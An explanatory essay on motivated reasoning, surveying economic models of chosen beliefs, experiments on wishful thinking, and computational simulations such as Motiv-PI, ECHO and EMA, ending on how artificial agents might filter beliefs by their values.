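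| Number of reports | She keeps all the evidence | She keeps only her latest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An agent who wants a claim to be true and keeps only her conclusion after each report starts every new judgement from a belief that her wish has already inflated, and she inflates it again. If she keeps the evidence instead, she starts each time from an undistorted record, and the uncertainty that lets her wish distort her judgement shrinks over time. This difference arises even when her wish is equally strong and she sees the same reports in both cases.

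Even a complete record won't help if the evidence can't show whether the belief an agent is protecting is false or her excuse for dismissing the evidence is true. A thousand critical stories from one newspaper could mean that the leader is bad or that the newspaper is biased against him. If a reader starts out equally unsure about both, with a variance of 1 for each, the reader's distortion will never fall below 0.50, however many stories that newspaper prints. Stories from many newspapers with unrelated biases would bring it down towards zero, since the reader would need a separate excuse for each newspaper. Checking the first newspaper's other reports against what happened would also help, if the reader were willing to do it.

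Evidence cannot change some people's beliefs. A person who stops looking for evidence has nothing new to update on. Huffman and colleagues mention another possibility, which involves no forgetting. Someone who gives a proposition a prior probability of zero can never come to believe it by Bayesian updating, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

People's beliefs can also change the evidence they later receive. Little, Mack and Pepinsky, in *Biased learning from elections*, model political parties that compete repeatedly and are unsure whether elections are fair. A party that wants to believe voters agree with it chooses a more extreme platform, which leads its rival to become more extreme too. When the party does badly, it can wrongly conclude that the election was unfair instead of correcting its view of the voters.

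Zimmermann points to a force that works the other way. As people become more confident, they find more of their feedback disappointing. A student who thinks she is average will be pleased to win two comparisons out of three, but one who is certain she is near the top should take the same result as bad news. This should keep her from becoming entirely deluded, unless she ignores bad news completely.

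Evidence often changes minds in the short run. *The Fairest Test* describes research on misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic in which beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among sceptics. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which information changed motivated beliefs, particularly when it conveyed a clear scientific consensus, but they add that such effects are often limited. Zimmermann's students also changed their minds at first, so these results are encouraging only if the changes last.

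The store managers provide rare evidence about the longer run. They had good conditions for learning, with clear results every quarter, regular meetings to discuss them and a large bonus at stake. Yet managers with at least two years' experience predicted the right fifth of the ranking 35% of the time, compared with 36% for those with less, and they were no less overconfident. Still, the correlation between predicted and actual results across all the managers was 0.47, so those who expected to do better usually did.

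## What could an agent gain by choosing its own beliefs?

A store manager who remembers her last ranking as better than it was may plan badly for the next quarter, but she may also feel happier in the meantime and work harder. Economists who study motivated reasoning start from this trade-off and treat a belief as something a person partly chooses for its benefits, despite its drawbacks.

In standard economic theory, beliefs matter only because they guide actions. Information can therefore never do harm, since a person can ignore it if it is useless. Newer models add belief-based utility, the benefit or harm a person gets from holding a belief, apart from any action it leads to. A patient who thinks she is probably healthy has a better week waiting for her test results than one who expects the worst, even if neither can do anything about the results.

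In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) discuss both this comfort and a second benefit, which comes from how beliefs affect action. Someone who is confident of success may persist with a task she would otherwise abandon, and she may persuade other people more easily if she has first persuaded herself.

### A belief with a price

Suppose a woman has started a business whose true chance of success, p, is 0.5, and imagine that she could pick her own belief, q. Hope is pleasant, and the strength of that pleasure is s. Errors are costly, because she will make decisions based on q, and the size of that cost is k. She picks the q that makes this total as large as possible:

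s·q − k(q − p)²

The best choice is q = p + s/(2k). If s = 0.2 and k = 1, she should believe that her chance of success is 0.6. If errors harm her a quarter as much (k = 0.25), she should believe it is 0.9. The more errors harm her, the closer her best belief is to the truth. If she took no pleasure in hope (s = 0), she would believe the truth.

Small errors do little harm because the loss grows with the square of the error. If k = 1, raising her belief from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.002 of pleasure and causes a loss of 0.0001. Some small amount of optimism therefore benefits her however large k is. Many real decisions are similar. For example, someone who invests slightly more than the ideal amount loses very little.

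Economists often give voters as an example of people with a low k, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Bénabou and Tirole think this is too simple, since political opinions also affect how voters see themselves and how others treat them.

### Workers who deny danger

George Akerlof and William Dickens published what was probably the first model of this kind in 1982. *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2004) quotes its premises that people have preferences about their own beliefs and some control over them. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) summarises the model. Workers choose an industry while they still see its dangers accurately, and they foresee that they will later play those dangers down and may then not invest in safety. They choose how dangerous to believe the work is, but the harm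 they risk by acting on that belief limits their choice.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. A worker has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost him 100, so the danger costs him 10 on average. Protective equipment that removes the danger will soon go on sale for 6. Until then, his fear is proportional to the risk he believes he faces, and he can't revise that belief later. He will buy the equipment only if he believes the risk is above 6%. The table adds the cost of his fear to the 6 he spends if he buys the equipment, or to the 10 he loses on average if he doesn't.

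| Risk he believes in | Buys the equipment? | Total cost if fear of the true risk costs 5 | Total cost if it costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | Yes | 11 | 14 |
| Just over 6% | Yes | 9 | 10.8 |
| 0% | No | 10 | 10 |

If his fear is moderate, he does best to play the risk down but still believe in enough of it to buy the equipment. If his fear is strong, he does best to deny the danger altogether and go without equipment that is worth more than its price. In symbols, with A for the cost of an accident, C for the price of the equipment and F for the cost of fearing the true risk p, denial is best when

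F × C/(pA) > pA − C

The left side is the least fear at which he would still buy the equipment, and the right side is what the equipment would save him. Akerlof and Dickens used their model to argue for safety regulation. In this example, a law requiring the equipment would let the worker deny the danger and still be safe, at a total cost of 6.

Real workers do not seem to deny danger completely. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* cites a 1979 study by Viscusi in which workers in riskier industries perceived more risk, and those who perceived risks earned higher wages. Workers in dangerous jobs also seemed to learn from experience and to quit if it was bad enough. But these findings don't rule out a milder form of denial, because if every worker perceived only half the true risk, their perceptions would still rise with the danger.

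### Optimal expectations

The people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model hold whichever probabilities would make their lives go best on average, counting both what happens to them and how they feel about the future beforehand. They keep these probabilities for good and apply Bayes' rule to whatever they learn. The general formula for well-being is

W = E[(1/T) × the sum over all periods t of Êₜ(U)]

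T is the number of periods in a life and U is the utility of everything the person consumes in it. Êₜ is what she expects at time t, given her own beliefs, and E is the average over what will really happen, given the true probabilities. For an investor who buys in one period and collects in the next, this reduces to

W = ½ × (expected utility on her own beliefs + expected utility on the true probabilities)

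The first term is the pleasure of looking forward, and the second is how she will actually fare. Optimism raises the first but lowers the second, because she has to invest according to the same beliefs that give her pleasure. She also can't believe in the impossible. If she has a lottery ticket, she can be certain that she will win, but she can't believe this without a ticket.

Brunnermeier and Parker derive several familiar kinds of behaviour from this. Investors overrate their own investments, and they buy lottery-like assets that lose money on average because a small chance of a fortune is pleasant to think about. Investors also disagree even when they have the same information. In one example, an asset has a 75% chance of a good return. At the market price, 78% of investors believe the chance is 82% and buy it, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it. Both beliefs are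 wrong, but each lets the investors who hold it look forward to winning their bet.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's basic model, a person can believe anything that is possible when errors do no harm, however weak the evidence for it. The model has nothing like Kunda's justification constraint. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that people may be unable to stray so far from reality, and suggest adding a penalty for larger distortions.

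### Choosing what to learn and what to remember

Eliaz and Spiegler studied a person who can choose her sources of information but not her beliefs, which she updates by Bayes' rule. This limits how much she can gain, because a Bayesian's possible later beliefs always average out to her present one. If a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that she is healthy, a perfect test is equally likely to raise her belief to 100% or lower it to 0%. If each percentage point of belief adds the same amount of pleasure, as it did for the business owner, she has no reason either to take the test or to avoid it. She has a reason to avoid it only if falling to 0% would hurt more than rising to 100% would please her.

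Even with that change, Eliaz and Spiegler found that the model could not explain a common pattern, in which patients want accurate tests when they are fairly sure they are healthy but avoid them when they are fairly sure they are ill. Roughly, if a patient who is confident she is healthy wants all the accuracy she can get, the model implies that she must also want a follow-up test after a bad first result. But a bad result would leave her fairly sure she is ill, which is when patients in this pattern avoid tests. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that economists drop the assumption of Bayesian updating.

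Bénabou and Tirole let people lose some of the evidence. In their framework, a person first gets good or bad news, then lives and acts on what she remembers of it, and finally learns the truth. What she chooses, usually without realising it, is how readily she forgets bad news, as Zimmermann's students seem to have done. The mistakes she will make limit this choice, and so does her own suspicion. If she knows her habits, then when she remembers no bad news, she should put the chance that the news was good at

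g / (g + (1 − g)f)

where g is the chance of good news and f is the chance that she forgets bad news. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely. If she forgets a tenth of her bad news, having none to remember makes her 91% sure that the news was good. If she forgets half, it makes her 67% sure, and if she forgets all of it, she is back at 50%. For a self-aware person whose pleasure rises in step with her belief, forgetting brings no extra comfort on average. She feels better after bad news but trusts good news less, and she still pays for her mistakes.

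An agent can still gain from forgetting if she has trouble making herself work. Suppose a student can compete for a prize worth 10 to her, and the effort is as bad for her as losing 4. In advance, she wants to try if her chance of winning is above 40%. But when the time comes to work, the prize feels distant and she values it only two-thirds as much, so she will try only if her chance is above 60%. She is about to learn whether her chance is 80% or 50%, which are equally likely. If she learns that it is 50% and remembers this, she won't work. If she always forgets bad news, and knows that she does, she will estimate her chance at 65% and work either way. When the news is bad, forgetting it gains her 1 on average, because a 50% chance of the prize is worth 5 and the effort takes away 4.

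The same habit can hurt her. If the bad news is that her chance is only 30%, forgetting it leaves her with an estimate of 55%, and she won't work even when the news was good. She then misses out on a competition that was worth 4 to her on average. She would have done better to remember bad news, because then she could trust good news when she got it.

A less flattering belief is sometimes more useful. Bénabou and Tirole point out that a talented athlete may be tempted to skip training, so she may do better to believe that her past wins were due to luck.

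Other people's beliefs also affect what a person gains from denial. If an employee's colleagues ignore warnings and carry on, a bad situation becomes worse for her and so more painful to admit, which gives her more reason to ignore the warnings too. Bénabou and Tirole call this "Mutually Assured Delusion". They argue that denial spreads in a group when it harms the other members, but is self-limiting when it helps them, because other people's optimism then makes the truth easier to bear.

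### Choosing which explanation to trust

A wish may also affect which explanation of the evidence a person trusts. Qiao calls each explanation a model, an account of how likely each piece of evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. In Qiao's urn experiment, the models were two carts, each with its own Urn X and Urn Y.

In one problem, both urns and both carts were equally likely. In Cart A, 70% of the balls in Urn X and 25% of those in Urn Y were purple. In Cart B, the figures were 35% and 85%. If a participant sees a purple ball, the chance that it came from Urn X is 74% if the cart is A and 29% if it is B. Cart B fits the evidence better because it produces purple balls 60% of the time, compared with 47.5% for Cart A. A Bayesian averages the two answers, giving Cart B somewhat more weight, and reaches 49%. Someone who trusts only the better-fitting model, Cart B, answers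 29%.

Now suppose she will earn more if the urn was X. In Qiao's theory, her wish multiplies the weight of every possibility involving Urn X by some number t greater than 1. This changes her answer within each model, and it also changes how well each model seems to fit:

apparent fit = ½ × (t × chance of purple from Urn X + chance of purple from Urn Y)

Cart A gains more from this than Cart B because its Urn X has more purple balls. Once t passes about 1.71, Cart A seems to fit better.

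| Strength of the wish (t) | Best-fitting cart | Belief in Urn X, trusting one cart | Belief in Urn X, averaging both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no wish) | B | 29% | 49% |
| 1.7 | B | 41% | 62% |
| 1.8 | A | 83% | 63% |

The wish hardly changes between the last two rows. The belief of the person who averages rises by about one point, while the belief of the person who trusts one cart jumps by 42 points. The person who trusts one cart may sincerely think she is following the best explanation of the evidence.

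This could explain why the extra payment affected participants who relied on one explanation much more than it affected the others. Of the seven participants who began close to the single-cart answers in this problem, six jumped to beliefs near those implied by the other cart when Urn X paid more. But seven is a very small sample, and participants reported only their beliefs, not which cart they trusted. The theory also implies that jumps should be more common when the two carts fit almost equally well. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant. The size of the main effect depends on how Qiao sorted participants into types. An alternative method that let the types differ in how error-prone they were nearly doubled the share of participants who seemed to rely on one explanation, to about a third, and reduced the effect on them from 8.4 points to 4.9.

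Qiao's agents think an outcome is more likely the better it would be for them, without weighing the benefits of a belief against the harm a mistake could do. Kovach (2015) had proposed a related model of cognitive dissonance, in which people give too much weight to possibilities in which their past actions turn out well. In *Priors and Desires*, an optimist who decides to go on a picnic becomes more confident of good weather, while one who stays at home does not, because the weather makes no difference to her. Raising the penalty for errors should reduce the bias if people trade comfort against accuracy, but should not by itself reduce it if beliefs respond to wishes in this automatic way.

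### Does the bias shrink when more is at stake?

A person can have a stake in being right (k in the business owner's case) or a stake in the outcome (s). The bias should shrink as k rises and grow as s rises.

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions in four experiments with 1,114 participants. In the first, participants briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. One of the two directions carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock. Their answers had no effect on the shock, so they had no reason to misreport what they saw. They correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns but only 68.6% of the threatening ones. The later experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money. Averaged over all four experiments, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for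 threatening ones.

Engelmann and colleagues derived their predictions from a formula of the same form as the business owner's, where s is the dread of the shock and k combines the bonus for a correct answer with the mental effort of believing something the evidence doesn't support. In their first three experiments, they multiplied the bonus by 20 to 200, but the bias did not shrink significantly. In the second experiment, the gap in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns was 16.6 points with a £0.10 bonus and 17.0 points with an £8 bonus. Participants took longer on the questions with larger bonuses and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate.

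The second experiment also varied how much participants could lose. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased the bias by 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Average anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, so this is a weaker test than the fifty-fold difference suggests.

In the fourth experiment, participants judged whether red or blue dots were in the majority and had up to 40 seconds, long enough to count many of them. This time the larger bonus improved accuracy, and it reduced the bias among those who had put in more effort and become more accurate, but not among the rest. The bias was also smaller for easier patterns in all four experiments. The bonus therefore seems to have worked by getting people to collect better evidence, which made comforting mistakes less likely. Participants who could not improve their evidence stayed biased regardless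 of the bonus. The people who responded to the bonus may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

Earlier research is mixed on whether people judge more accurately when more is at stake. Engelmann and colleagues cite one study in which people were more optimistic about hypothetical events than about real ones, and another in which football fans overrated their team even when offered up to $50 for accuracy. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that people with more to lose judge probabilities better, and give weather forecasters and people who publish betting odds as examples. But people who judge probabilities badly are unlikely to last in these professions.

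There is better evidence that having a stake in an outcome affects what people predict. Bénabou and Tirole describe a 1995 experiment in which pairs of people prepared to negotiate over a traffic accident and predicted what a judge had awarded. Their predictions differed widely if they learned which side they were on before reading the case, and much less if they learned it afterwards. Bénabou and Tirole also cite a 2011 experiment in which participants' predictions of a price depended on whether they would gain from a high or a low price, and on how much. Engelmann and colleagues report that a later study failed to replicate the 2011 result and found pessimism instead.

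On this evidence, having a stake in a conclusion can bias people, but the bias does not reliably grow with the stake or shrink when being wrong has worse consequences. The shock and money experiments also do not support Kunda's opposite suspicion, that people become more biased when more is at stake, since larger bonuses did not make participants more biased.

### Choosing without knowing it

One objection is that nobody can knowingly choose a belief. If the business owner knows that her true chance, p, is 0.5, she can't believe it is 0.9 just because believing so is pleasant. Yet she needs to know p to work out the best belief, q.

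Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is "hard-wired and subconscious, not conscious". The person doesn't know the true probabilities and can't work them out from her own beliefs. The equation describes where her beliefs end up, but she never solves it. They suggest that people may approach a problem optimistically, then think harder about whether they are right when more depends on it. She controls only how hard she thinks. This fits the dot-counting experiment, where extra effort produced better evidence. It could also explain the experiments in which the bonus had no effect, since a hard-wired tendency might suit the usual consequences of errors without adjusting to an £8 bonus. But that defence makes the theory harder to refute.

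Bénabou and Tirole argue that people influence their beliefs through attention, memory and the information they seek. For example, a man can leave an envelope from the hospital unopened without deciding what to believe about his health. For this to work, he can't be too clear about why he is doing it, but they think a flimsy excuse is often enough.

These replies make the choice less mysterious, though they do not show that it is rational in the philosophers' sense. They also do not explain how a person's beliefs could be more accurate where errors do more harm. Something in her must respond to the real risk without her being aware of it, and the models' equations specify only what that process should achieve.

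## What processes could produce the selection in a mind or a machine?

An equation for the best belief does not explain how anyone arrives at it. To simulate motivated reasoning, a programmer must specify that process by deciding how to store a wish, how to detect that a conclusion would be unwelcome, and what to change in response.

Kunda helped write such a program before her 1990 paper. *Hot Cognition* (Thagard and Kunda, 1987) describes Motiv-PI, which extends an earlier program that solved problems and learned general rules from examples. Motiv-PI represents a woman called Sandra, who drinks coffee, smokes, and wants to be healthy, happy, rich and successful. Each motive has a fixed priority and a varying level of activation. Sandra's health matters more to her than her career, but on a busy day her career may be more active in her mind.

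Suppose Motiv-PI receives examples of coffee drinkers who developed fibrocystic disease, a breast condition. These suggest the general rule that women who drink coffee get the disease. Before accepting the rule, the program infers that Sandra would be ill if it were true, which conflicts with her wish to be healthy. It therefore searches for counterexamples and raises the amount of evidence it requires. If the rule had been good news for her, the program would have searched for supporting examples and lowered the requirement. If the rule had affected none of her motives, it would have applied its ordinary standard.

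The memory search works backwards from the desired answer. To show that Sandra is extraverted, the program finds a rule that sociable people are extraverted, then looks for signs that she is sociable, such as going to a lot of parties. It stops once it reaches the conclusion, so it may never retrieve the occasions when she was shy. Ordinary problem-solving programs search in the same way, and the search is one-sided only because it starts from the desired conclusion. Kunda later made a similar suggestion, that asking a one-sided question might be enough to make the search one-sided. The change in the standard of evidence goes beyond ordinary problem solving, and Thagard and Kunda acknowledged that nothing yet directly supported it.

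Sandra can't believe whatever she likes, because overwhelming evidence meets even the higher standard. The program then re-evaluates how much the threatened goal matters to her.

Motiv-PI also shows how a mind could respond to a threat without being aware of it. But the model has to infer the threat, sometimes through several steps. For example, it infers that doing well in graduate school leads to a good first job, which leads to a successful career. If people work this way, they should be less biased about conclusions whose personal consequences are hard to see.

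### Beliefs that settle together

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed models in which beliefs affect one another all at once. In his program ECHO, each proposition is a node in a network, with a number for how strongly the reasoner accepts it. Positive links connect hypotheses to the evidence they explain, and negative links connect propositions that conflict. The program adjusts all the numbers repeatedly until they stop changing. A later version, HOTCO (short for "hot coherence"), also gives nodes emotional values, which represent how much the reasoner likes or dislikes what the nodes stand for. These values affect which propositions the reasoner accepts.

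Thagard applied both programs to the trial of O. J. Simpson, the former American football star. In 1995 a jury acquitted Simpson of murdering his ex-wife Nicole and Ron Goldman. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* lists the evidence against him, including his history of jealousy and abuse, and blood in his car that matched his own and Goldman's. His lawyers suggested that drug dealers had committed the murders and that the police had framed him.

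A network of four nodes is enough to show how feelings could affect a juror. Two nodes are the blood and the history of jealousy, and the other two are the hypotheses that Simpson was guilty and that the police framed him. Guilt would explain both pieces of evidence, but framing would explain only the blood. Suppose each explanation adds 0.3 to a hypothesis, and each hypothesis reduces the other by half its own strength. In a simplified version of the arithmetic,

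guilt = 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 × framing

framing = 0.3 − 0.5 × guilt + feeling

where "feeling" is the boost that a juror's dislike of the police gives to the framing hypothesis. If the juror has no such feeling, the first round gives 0.6 for guilt and 0.3 for framing. The two then push each other down, to 0.45 and 0 in the second round, and eventually settle at 0.6 and 0.

If the feeling is worth 0.45, the two beliefs settle at 0.3 for guilt and 0.6 for framing. The juror's belief in guilt has halved, although the evidence is the same and the feeling concerned only the police. One more piece of evidence that only guilt explains would reverse the result, to 0.7 for guilt and 0.4 for framing. We could find the winner in a network this small by adding up the support for each side, but in a larger network a feeling can affect beliefs several links away.

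In *Why wasn't O.J. convicted?* (2003), Thagard compared four explanations of the verdict: explanatory coherence, Bayesian probability, wishful thinking and emotional coherence. He simulated all but wishful thinking, and concluded that emotional coherence was the most plausible. In that explanation, unlike in simple wishful thinking, the jurors' feelings have to compete with the evidence.

But matching one known verdict is weak support for a model. In the four-node example, any feeling above 0.3 favours framing and any feeling below it favours guilt, so the model can produce either result. The boost also need not come from a feeling. The defence presented evidence of a detective's racist behaviour, and some jurors may have had their own reasons to distrust the police. A positive link from that evidence to the framing hypothesis would change the numbers in exactly the same way as dislike.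 *Inferring and Explaining* adds that jurors could doubt Simpson's guilt without believing in a police plot. They needed to consider only the possibility that he did not do it, which is much vaguer than either of the two detailed stories.

In at least one mock trial, the program ECHO also reached the same verdicts as the participants without any emotional values. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* used ECHO to model the stories that participants had constructed about the case.

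There is better evidence that beliefs adjust to fit one another. In one experiment, college students rated legal arguments before seeing a complicated case and again after reaching a verdict. Their ratings shifted to support their verdict, and so did their memories of their first ratings. Their new views also influenced their decisions in a second case that raised different legal issues. The students had no obvious stake in the outcome, so a conclusion can apparently change how people see the evidence even if they did not want that conclusion beforehand.

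Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, use this process to explain many biases that psychologists have usually studied separately. They think the process is useful most of the time but prone to bias when part of the network dominates the rest. Either a strong wish or a strong prior belief could dominate in this way.

### A biased start or biased weighing

A coherence network processes all its evidence together, whereas evidence-accumulation models add it up one piece at a time and reach a decision when the total crosses a threshold. Researchers designed these models for quick judgements, such as which way a pattern of dots is moving, but they can also represent a wish.

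A woman trying to decide whether her new job is going well might see a series of small signs, half good and half bad, in random order. She makes up her mind once she has seen three more of one kind than the other. If she is unbiased, she is equally likely to reach either conclusion.

Her wish for the job to go well could affect her decision in two ways. She might start her count with the good signs one ahead, or she might start it even but mistake one bad sign in nine for a good one. The table shows how often she would decide that the job is going well.

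| | Decides when one side is 3 ahead | Decides when one side is 6 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 50% |
| Starts one ahead | 67% | 58% |
| Misreads one bad sign in nine | 66% | 79% |

The two biases look almost the same when she decides quickly. If she is more careful, the effect of the head start shrinks, but the effect of misreading grows because she has more signs to misread. An accuracy goal that only made her gather more evidence would therefore reduce one bias and worsen the other. This is one way Kunda's suspicion about high stakes could be right.

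Researchers can distinguish the two biases by how long people take to decide. If a person starts out closer to the conclusion she wants, her fastest decisions will mostly favor it, while her slowest will be split about evenly. If she instead reads the evidence as more favorable than it is, the share of decisions favoring that conclusion will be the same at every speed.

In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants judged whether they were in a desirable state, which brought more rewards than losses, or an undesirable one. Although they had an incentive to be accurate, they favoured the desirable answer and looked at less evidence before giving it. A model with both kinds of bias fitted their behaviour better than a model with only one.

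A brain-imaging experiment published in the same year also found bias in both responses and perception. Participants judged whether blended pictures showed more of a face or more of a scene, and the researchers gave them a reason to want one answer. Accurate answers earned the most money, but participants still tended to see what they wanted. The response bias was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and the perceptual bias with activity in areas that respond to faces or scenes. This suggests that participants' wishes affected how they processed the pictures as well as which answer they gave.

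These experiments concern judgements about pictures or simple states, so we can learn little from them about how people reason about politics or their health. Biased weighing can also occur without a wish, as in other perception experiments where people's brains accumulated evidence more readily when it confirmed a view they already held.

### Characters that cope by changing their beliefs

Some programs simulate a character who acts on her beliefs and also changes them to feel better. Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe one called EMA (for "emotion and adaptation"), which is based on the psychology of emotion. It keeps track of what a character believes, wants and intends, and continuously rates events by how desirable and likely they are and how much control she has over them. An undesirable event that might happen produces fear. The most intense of the emotions she has just attended to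 then determines how she copes.

Marsella and Gratch based their main example on a video of an actor holding an umbrella when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds she seemed to go from surprise to fear, raised the umbrella, and then became concerned for the bird. In EMA's version, she believes that hitting the bird has an 80% chance of stopping it, so she can deal with the danger by taking action.

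When a character has little control, EMA favours changing her attitudes instead. She can lower the probability she gives to a bad outcome (wishful thinking), stop checking for bad news, blame someone else involved, care less about the threatened goal, or take more pleasure in a side benefit. EMA represents her goals by how much she values each outcome, and these values can affect both what she attends to and what she believes.

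In EMA, wishful thinking lowers a probability by a fixed percentage, without the character having to find a reason. Suppose a character thinks a disaster is 70% likely and wishful thinking takes off a fifth each time. After one round she thinks it is 56% likely, and after ten rounds less than 8%. EMA's designers acknowledged that unchecked wishful thinking could let a character wish away the inevitable. They suggested that links between beliefs might limit it, as such links do in Thagard's networks.

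They also tested EMA's predictions on 107 adults, who played the board game Battleship for up to $10. Each participant's opponent was secretly working for the researchers and used a hidden camera to control who won. According to EMA, losing players should care less about winning, try less hard and overestimate their chances. Losing players did come to care less about winning, and there was weaker evidence that they tried less hard.

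The prediction about wishful thinking failed. Among losing players, those who had most wanted to win were less optimistic than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wanting to win correlated with greater optimism only among players who were already winning (a correlation of 0.46). People may find it easier to exaggerate good news than to deny bad news, but those who most wanted to win may also have been more confident from the start.

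*Modeling Self-Deception within a Decision-Theoretic Framework* (Ito, Pynadath and Marsella, 2010) divides wishful thinking into three steps. The agent works out which beliefs it would like to have, shifts its actual beliefs towards or away from them, and then decides what to do. For example, an agent might have evidence that a plan has a 20% chance of success but want to be certain of success. If it moves a quarter of the way towards certainty, it will act as if the chance were 40%. This model is closer than EMA to the economists' models of chosen beliefs, because the agent identifies a desired belief before it changes its actual beliefs.

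### Assumptions for agents that cannot wait

An agent may also adopt a belief because it needs to act and has no time to find out more. In *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions* (1982), the computer scientist Jon Doyle gave a formal account of how artificial agents could do this. He borrowed William James's phrase "the will to believe" for the judgement that it is better to take a position and risk being wrong than to take none.

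Doyle's agents use rules of the form "A without B gives C". If an agent believes A and does not believe B, it should assume C. For example, it might assume that a bird can fly unless it believes that the bird can't. Doyle interprets each rule as a pair of preferences. The agent prefers having an opinion to having none, and it prefers C to the alternative.

Two rules can conflict. Suppose an agent assumes that Republicans are not pacifists and that Quakers are, unless it knows otherwise. Richard Nixon was a Republican and a Quaker. The agent can consistently believe that he was a pacifist or that he wasn't, and each belief satisfies one rule and prevents the other from applying. Doyle thinks the agent should normally pick one, just as a hungry person who can afford either a doughnut or a bagel should buy one rather than go hungry. But the agent can also have rules for when to suspend judgement.

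The preference for having some opinion, whatever that opinion is, resembles the need for closure that Kruglanski studied. But Doyle also allows an agent to adopt a rule simply because using it brings more success, so practical benefits can influence what the agent believes. When the rules permit two sets of beliefs, as they do for Nixon, a wish could also determine which set the agent adopts without breaking any rule, though Doyle does not model this.

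An agent of this kind can make an assumption only if it has a rule that leads to the assumption and believes none of the rule's exceptions. Doyle also expects the agent to correct mistakes when it discovers them, while changing as few of its other beliefs as possible.

### Could unpleasant thoughts train themselves away?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, have proposed that motivated reasoning may come from reinforcement learning. An agent that learns this way repeats actions that bring more reward than expected and avoids those that bring less. If thinking about something is a kind of action, a person could learn to avoid unpleasant thoughts as she learns to avoid a hot stove. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

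Reward can't train the whole brain. Alexander points out that seeing a lion is very unpleasant, so a visual system trained by reward would learn not to see lions, and the person would be eaten. Perception must therefore learn in some other way, perhaps by predicting what will happen next. The hypothesis is more plausible for the processes that choose what to think about.

Suppose a man can think about his debts, which feels bad (−1), or his holiday, which feels good (+1). Each time he has one of these thoughts, he updates its value:

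new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

His probability of choosing each thought is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. At first both values are zero, so he is equally likely to think about either. As the value of thinking about his debts approaches −1 and the other value approaches +1, the chance that he thinks about his debts falls toward 12%, without his ever having to decide to ignore them.

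Now suppose thinking about his debts leads him to pay them off, and he later feels relief worth 3. If he connects the relief with the thought, the thought's value rises towards +2 and he will choose it 73% of the time. The hypothesis therefore implies that people will avoid unpleasant thoughts mostly when the benefits come late, or when they don't associate the benefits with the thought.

One advantage of this account is that people don't have to know the truth to hide it from themselves. It also fits Zimmermann's finding that students' memory of bad news about their test scores faded over a month, but was better when they were paid more to recall it. The students may have learned to avoid an unpleasant memory until it became worth recalling, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and they may simply have had little reason to think about their scores.

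The main objection to the idea that unpleasant thoughts fade away is that people often can't stop thinking about what they fear. *Fear-driven inference* (Thagard, 2014) describes people who come to believe things they don't want to be true about their health, relationships or children. Thagard thinks they mistake a feeling that something is wrong for evidence that it is. If unpleasant thoughts faded, jealousy and health anxiety should go away on their own. A defender could reply that alarm holds attention however unpleasant it is, which would make sense for an animal that has seen a lion. But the defender would then have to explain why an unpaid bill makes one person worry all night and another leave the envelope unopened.

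Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains attention and retrieval better than acceptance. The man who avoids thinking about his debts may still know roughly what he owes if someone asks him. He would form a false belief only if he then reasoned without that knowledge, for example by concluding that he could afford a more expensive holiday.

### Does the agent need a justification?

Kunda's justification constraint suggests a way to compare these processes. We can give each agent a strong wish to reach a conclusion but no reasons to support that conclusion, and see whether the agent still reaches it.

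Motiv-PI does not reach a desired conclusion without evidence, as long as its lowered standard still requires some. Doyle's agent doesn't either, because it has no rule that leads to the conclusion. The four-node network can. If we remove the blood, the framing hypothesis has nothing to explain, but a feeling of 0.45 still gives it a strength of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for guilt. An evidence-accumulation model with a large enough head start will reach a decision before any evidence arrives. EMA can lower a probability without giving a reason, and an agent trained by reward can think about something else instead.

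The models without the constraint may still describe snap judgements and avoidance well. They are less suited to cases where people seem to need information to support the conclusion they want, as with the men in Omoto and Borgida's study who knew little about their future dates and did not come to like them more.

Distraction might also help show which process people use. Searching for a justification takes effort, so a distracted person should be worse at it, whereas an automatic feeling should affect her at least as much as before. *Motivated Reasoning I* (2006) reports that Lodge and Taber, who think feelings come first, expect people to reason from their wishes more when they are distracted or short of time. Yet in the experiments Molden and Higgins describe, people with extra work to do were less critical of unwelcome evidence. This supports effortful search, at least as an explanation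 for how people reject bad news.

Motiv-PI comes closest to Kunda's 1990 account, but it accepts welcome conclusions on less evidence than it would normally need, so even the evidence it selects might not persuade an impartial observer. To match her account more closely, a program could search memory in the same biased way but apply its ordinary standard to whatever it found. Suppose it normally concludes that someone is a good student if it retrieves at least five more successes than failures. If Sandra has had ten of each, but the program retrieves seven successes and one failure, it will conclude that she is a good student. An observer who saw only those eight results would agree.

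## How can an artificial agent's knowledge base be filtered by its values?

Motiv-PI starts from one conclusion that Sandra wants and searches for support for it. Many other artificial agents follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which some propositions describe the world, others describe the agent's goals, and actions lead from the current state to the goals. Wyner and colleagues point out that this model does not specify how the agent selects the propositions it reasons about. A household robot could represent the temperature of every room, the age of the carpet and its owner's political opinions, and something has to determine which of these it uses.

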